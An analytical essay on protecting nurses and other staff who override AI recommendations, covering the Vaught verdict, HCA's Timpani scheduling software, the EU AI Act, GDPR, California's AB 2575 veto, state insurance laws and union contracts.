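Professional bodies feared the verdict would make staff hide mistakes. Begley (2022) spoke for American hospitals' nursing leaders in *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, predicting a "chilling effect" on safety. The American Nurses Association gave the same warning, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a safety organisation, said the conviction made patients less safe.

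Interviews suggest that some nurses did become more fearful. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at a teaching hospital between May and July 2022 for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. One said she would be "more cautious about overriding anything". Some said they would now wait for a doctor's written order instead of acting on a spoken one, even if this delayed treatment. Others described drug-cabinet overrides as an everyday part of care, so extra caution about them is dangerous when a patient's heart has stopped.

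The sample was eight volunteers, recruited partly through one another while the case was still in the news, so it can't show how common these feelings were. They also described what they expected to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

The few figures available suggest the opposite. A year after the verdict, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic both told Becker's Hospital Review that staff were reporting more errors. But Covid had eased, leaving staff more time for paperwork. Hackensack had also linked its reporting system to patients' records and started a monthly award for reporting near misses. These changes could have hidden a chilling effect, and two hospital groups that chose to share good results with a trade magazine may not be typical. To test whether the verdict discouraged reporting, a researcher would need error reports from many hospitals before and after March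 2022 and an independent count of errors, for instance from patients' records.

### Protecting people who stop the work

Some hospitals go further than tolerating mistakes and tell staff to halt anything that looks unsafe. Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, adopted this "stop the line" idea from Toyota in 2002. Toyota's factory workers can halt production when they see a defect. At Virginia Mason, any employee can raise a patient-safety alert, and managers must respond and suspend the work if the danger is serious. The policy covers doubtful decisions by colleagues as well as by machines.

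A rise in reports is hard to interpret, though supporters of such policies often cite it. If a hospital has 1,000 errors a year and staff report 200, a doubling of reports after a new policy could mean that staff have become twice as willing to report the same 1,000 errors, or that errors have doubled to 2,000 and staff still report one in five. A fall in lawsuits or injuries would be more persuasive, but hospitals that adopt these policies usually change their equipment, training and management in the same years. Randomly choosing which wards start first would separate the policy's effect from the effects of those other changes.

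Another limit of a right to stop is that it protects a nurse who refuses to give a drug the software recommends, but not one who gives a drug the software is withholding. The Philadelphia patients suffered because their treatment was delayed. A hospital that praised staff for every halt and was suspicious of those who went ahead could cause more delays like these.

### Nurses and AI

Nurses increasingly work with software that scores how ill patients are, warns of complications and schedules shifts. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, 40 percent of nurses whose workplaces used software to predict patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024).

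An opinion piece in American Nurse puts the sample at 2,300 nurses. It wrongly says that most of those in workplaces where AI heavily directs care can't override it; the figure is 40 percent. It also reports that 69 percent of these nurses said the software routinely contradicted what they knew to be right. The union ran the survey while campaigning against such systems, and nurses who disliked the software may have been keener to answer. Nobody checked whether the nurses or the software had been correct when they disagreed.

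*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, begins with a nurse called Susan who arrives for a shift she had asked not to work. All week she had looked for someone able to override the scheduling software. Susan is fictional, but Wells and Park based her day on the experiences of real nurses. They used focus groups and news and industry sources. Focus groups are good at revealing problems that managers have missed, but they can't show how many nurses have them. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses who took part said a scheduling program had made them work six shifts in a row.

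Wells and Park examine Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital company HCA Healthcare developed with the software firm Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Wired. HCA has introduced Timpani at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a nurses' union leader, told Wired that she requested 50 particular shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time.

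Retzloff also described shifts when all four of her colleagues were inexperienced, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she helped her colleagues. Five nurses elsewhere made similar complaints about Timpani. HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions about schedules.

Both accounts could be true. A manager may be able to change the schedule while the bedside nurse can only appeal or try to swap shifts. The success of her appeal then depends on whether a manager has the time and nerve to override the schedule. HCA could support its position by publishing how often managers change Timpani's schedules, and how often they do so when a nurse objects. Nurses would need to compare refusals under Timpani with refusals under handwritten schedules, because managers must have refused many requests then too. The dispute continues, and HCA nurses called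 a protest in Tampa for 2 December 2026 to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

OR Manager (2025) reports that the union wants protection for nurses who override AI, and some nurses have sought it in their contracts. Hospital leaders respond that they are short of staff and that AI can take over routine tasks. In the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, says false alarms are so common that she struggles to tell which alarms are accurate. Michelle Collins, a nursing dean quoted in the same article, thinks it would be foolish to reject the technology, although it misses signs such as a patient's expression or smell.

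Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why a nurse might be wrong to dismiss such a warning. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise describes a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. Software can combine that rise with a slight fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old infection that the patient forgot to mention. A nurse who sees only a mildly unwell patient may be missing some of this information.

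A hospital could learn more by letting nurses record their own scores next to the software's and comparing both with what happened to the patients. The comparison would have to include cases where the nurse and the software agreed. If nurses were right in most disagreements about breathing but wrong in most about sepsis, the hospital could let them override breathing scores freely but ask for a second opinion before they override sepsis scores.

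## Laws, contracts and company rules on overriding AI

A rule can give someone the power to override an automated decision without protecting her when she uses it. American airline captains have the final say on fuel, yet US Airways could still order eight of them into training. Most of the laws below require a qualified person to be able to reject the software's output, but they don't stop her employer from counting the rejection against her.

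### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires each such system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

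Neither article forbids an employer to penalise an overseer for overriding. She could argue that she has no real authority if she would lose her job for using it, or that two minutes a case does not give her the necessary support. If a regulator agreed, it could fine the employer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but she would receive none of the money. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. A benefits officer who reported that her office forbade overrides could therefore claim protection for the report but not for the overrides, a gap much like the one in aviation's just-culture law.

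These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. The same amendments relaxed employers' duty to teach staff about AI, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

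Even then, Articles 14 and 26 would probably not help the claims reviewer with the plumber's note, because the high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not household claims.

### Data protection and meaningful review

European data-protection law already applies to her office. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An employer can't avoid the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. The EU's data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly consider all the data.

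This gives the employer a legal reason to want real reviews, because its decisions may otherwise count as solely automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employer with an override rate as low as the Polish job centres' 0.58 percent might struggle to show that its staff made the decisions. But Article 22 gives rights to the claimant, and a reviewer whose manager punished her for overriding would have to look to employment law for protection.

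In guidance on AI and data protection first published in 2020, Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises that reviewers should have the authority to override the system and be confident that their employer won't penalise them for it. The regulator says policies and training can't create that confidence without a supportive culture. It also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An employer that followed this advice would have to examine acceptances as well as overrides, much as in equal review. But guidance of this kind doesn't give employees a right to compensation or to get their jobs back.

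### What California signed and what it vetoed

California came close to giving health workers such a right in 2026. State assembly member Liz Ortega had heard from nurses that their managers expected them to follow AI. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, she describes a "double bind" in which nurses take the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Wells and Park report that hospitals often expect nurses to use AI tools without giving guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors.

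Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed staff can exercise independent professional judgement when they use AI advice. He vetoed Ortega's bill, AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against staff for overriding that advice. The physician Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that clinicians therefore keep their judgement but get no new protection for disagreeing with an algorithm.

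Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The two he rejected would have protected health workers.

The table compares AB 2575, as described in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), with a federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

| | California's AB 2575 | Federal Right to Override Act |
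|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 | Introduced on 9 October 2025; not enacted |
| Who it would cover | Workers who provide direct patient care | Health professionals, and people who decide coverage for health plans |
| Protected choices | Overriding the output or relying on it | Overriding the output |
| Forbidden grounds for a penalty | "Based solely on" the choice | "Because" the person overrode |
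| Enforcement | State Labor Commissioner, through citations and lawsuits | Labor Department, with penalties of up to $76,987, or $769,870 for repeat violations |

LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) records no step for the federal bill beyond its introduction. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The California Assembly approved the final version of AB 2575 by 51 votes to 16, three short of the two-thirds majority it would need to override the veto.

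### Who should judge a disputed override?

Newsom objected that AB 2575 would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise. The bill's drafters had tried to prevent this by not requiring the Commissioner to rule on whether a nurse had given proper care, and by leaving malpractice and licensing to the courts and professional boards.

The objection still has some force. Suppose a nurse ignores a sepsis warning, the patient deteriorates, and the hospital suspends her. She says the suspension is for the override, and the hospital says it is for poor care. The Commissioner could consider evidence for the hospital's explanation, but would find it hard to judge without some view of what a competent nurse would have done. A law could send that question to a panel of clinicians, but experts disagree too. For example, the Tennessee nursing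 board first cleared RaDonda Vaught and later revoked her licence.

The word "solely" would have made AB 2575 fairly easy to avoid, because an employer with a second reason for a penalty, such as late paperwork, could argue that the override was not the only cause. naviHealth had both kinds of complaint about Amber Lynch, the coordinator it dismissed. The bill also left staff bound by their employer's written policies, except any that required them to accept the AI's output. A telephone nurse might therefore have had the right to reject a program's advice but still been disciplined for a long call if she spent 40 minutes checking it.

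The federal bill is broader, forbidding penalties that include a bad appraisal, a missed promotion, a heavier work schedule and a retaliatory investigation. It would probably cover naviHealth's coordinators, because it includes people health plans employ to make coverage decisions. A manager who marked a coordinator down for exceeding the predicted number of days would have to explain why that was not a penalty for overriding. The bill also requires employers to let staff override "in a timely manner", which might rule out some hard stops like the one in Philadelphia.

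### Protecting one choice or both

AB 2575 would have protected nurses who relied on the AI as well as those who overrode it. This is fairer, but under the blame formula from the theory section it could discourage overrides. Suppose wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding the AI each carry a blame of 1, half from the employer and half from courts and licensing boards, and overriding takes an effort of 0.1. The override threshold is then 0.55. Removing the employer's blame for overrides alone, as the federal bill would, lowers it to 0.40. Removing the employer's blame for both choices raises it to 0.60, because the nurse faces less blame for wrongly accepting, while overriding still takes the same effort.

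The two bills would have the same effect where the employer punishes only overrides. Suppose an accepted error brings blame of 0.2, all from the courts, and a wrong override brings 0.2 from the courts and 0.8 from the employer. Either bill would greatly lower the threshold for overriding, from 0.92 to 0.75, but a nurse who was 70 percent sure the automated decision was wrong would still do better for herself by accepting it.

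The federal bill would also forbid employers to share data on how often a particular professional follows or overrides AI, except to inform patients or in legal proceedings. This would make it harder to rank nurses by their override rates, as one airline ranked captains by how little fuel they landed with. But the bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether supervisors could look at the figures. If they couldn't, they would also struggle to find nurses whose overrides were unusually good, or who never overrode anything. The employer could still study how well the AI performed.

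### Liability for failing to override

AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits brought after a clinician accepts bad advice from an AI. A company can sometimes escape liability by showing that a later event, which lawyers call a superseding cause, broke the link between its conduct and the harm. The bill would have stopped AI developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override was a superseding cause. The aim was to keep the clinician from becoming a "moral crumple zone".

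She could still have had to pay, because developers and hospitals could have argued that she shared the fault, and the provision did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed staff. The provision would mainly have given patients someone else to sue. Newsom did not discuss it in his veto message, according to Nonalgorithmic, so his reasons for rejecting it are unknown.

An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, HB 4804, would require employers to train nurses in an AI system's known failures and give them access to the data behind its recommendations, according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary. Nurses with that information could override the system more accurately. But the bill would also make nurses' breaches of its AI rules grounds for professional discipline.

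### When software judges the employee

California has enacted protection for staff whom an automated system assesses. Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026). The Act forbids employers to rely solely on AI to dismiss or discipline workers. If AI helps with such a decision, a person must verify it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

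This could help an employee who overrides often. If monitoring software flagged her override rate and recommended a warning, a manager would have to check the case first, but could still give the warning. The Act also bars retaliation, but only against employees who use their rights under it. CDF Labor Law (2026) puts the civil penalty for a violation at $500, which may be too little to deter some employers.

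### Insurance denials

American states have required human decisions far more often than they have protected the people who make them. A 2024 California law requires a licensed physician or other health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, according to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024). Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have banned insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, *POZ* magazine reports. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes restrictions on insurers' use of AI that six more states passed in the first half of 2026. Two of the six laws concern downcoding, or paying a claim as if the patient had received a cheaper service.

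| State | Start date | What AI may not do without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 1 July 2026 | Downcode a claim |
| Minnesota | 25 August 2026 | Deny coverage |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Deny coverage |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Deny coverage |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | Deny coverage |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | Downcode a claim |

An insurer could satisfy a ban on purely automated denials and still discourage overrides. UnitedHealth Group says that only physicians deny coverage, but naviHealth's 1 percent target applied to the coordinators. A law that requires a doctor's signature also doesn't ensure that the doctor has time to read the file.

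Alabama's law goes further by regulating the grounds for a decision. According to Holland & Knight (2026), insurers using AI must base their decisions on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and certify each year that the AI does not rely on group datasets. Under such a rule, an insurer could not answer a nurse's objection the way naviHealth's training document suggested, just by pointing to similar patients. That gives a reviewer a better argument for overriding the AI, though making it would still take courage.

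### Union contracts

Contracts could protect staff who override AI, even without new legislation. The union National Nurses United demands that nurses be able to override AI when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge." Employers have mostly agreed to something weaker, giving workers a say in which systems are introduced.

Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital starts using it. Kane, who heads the New York State Nurses Association, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state. A 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of health unions is broader. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive attempt by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of the technology's use. 1199SEIU's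 *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025) reports that a union at Kaleida Health proposed in 2025 that the employer give notice of major new technology and access to managers who understand it.

Early review may prevent more bad decisions than a right to override, because nurses who spot a flaw in advance can have it fixed for every patient. But it does little for a nurse who disagrees with an approved system during a shift.

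Universities have negotiated over similar questions. One memorandum in *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a collection from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), provides for talks about using AI to replace or automate "the professional judgment, expertise or discretion" of staff. That wording is relevant to overrides, but a right to talks leaves the decision with the university. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), apparently a proposal in continuing negotiations, records that the university rejected the union's wording on AI. It would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion", with a committee to hear any concerns.

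A clause protecting overrides would need to cover more than dismissal. Lynch's former colleagues described retraining and questions from managers, and the telephone nurses feared low monthly scores. The clause could bar the employer from counting good-faith overrides in appraisals and require any quota to allow time for them. Staff would also need to know who decides whether an override was in good faith. Unions usually have an advantage over an individual employee in such disputes, because they can go to an arbitrator and pay for a clinical expert.

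### Company rules for AI models

Some companies are also writing rules for the models themselves. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. THE Journal reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

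Rules like these make it technically possible to stop a model, but whether an employee dares to do it depends on her employer. If she halts a model halfway through paying 5,000 suppliers and the payments turn out to have been correct, the suppliers will complain about late payments and her manager will want to know why she stopped it. A business that adopted Nadella's principle would need to decide in advance how to treat her and who counts as "authorised". If only senior managers are authorised, a clerk who notices a problem has to report it to one of them while the payments continue.

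### How to test these rules

The EU's high-risk duties have not started and AB 2575 never became law, so neither has any results to study. The state insurance laws are easier to study because they start at different times. Researchers could compare denials in Alabama, where the law began in October 2026, with those in Georgia, where it begins three months later. Three months is a short period for a comparison, and a fall in denials might mean fewer wrongful refusals or more payments for unnecessary care. Independent clinicians would need to review a sample of approved and refused requests to tell which.

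Even a good study of those laws would test only the effect of requiring a human decision. To test the effect of protecting staff who override the software, a hospital group could introduce a no-penalty clause at a random half of its sites, keeping software and staffing the same at all of them. Clinicians who didn't know which sites had the clause could judge a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations. If the clause worked, the number of wrong recommendations accepted would fall by more than the number of wrong overrides rose, or at least by enough to prevent more harm than the extra overrides caused.
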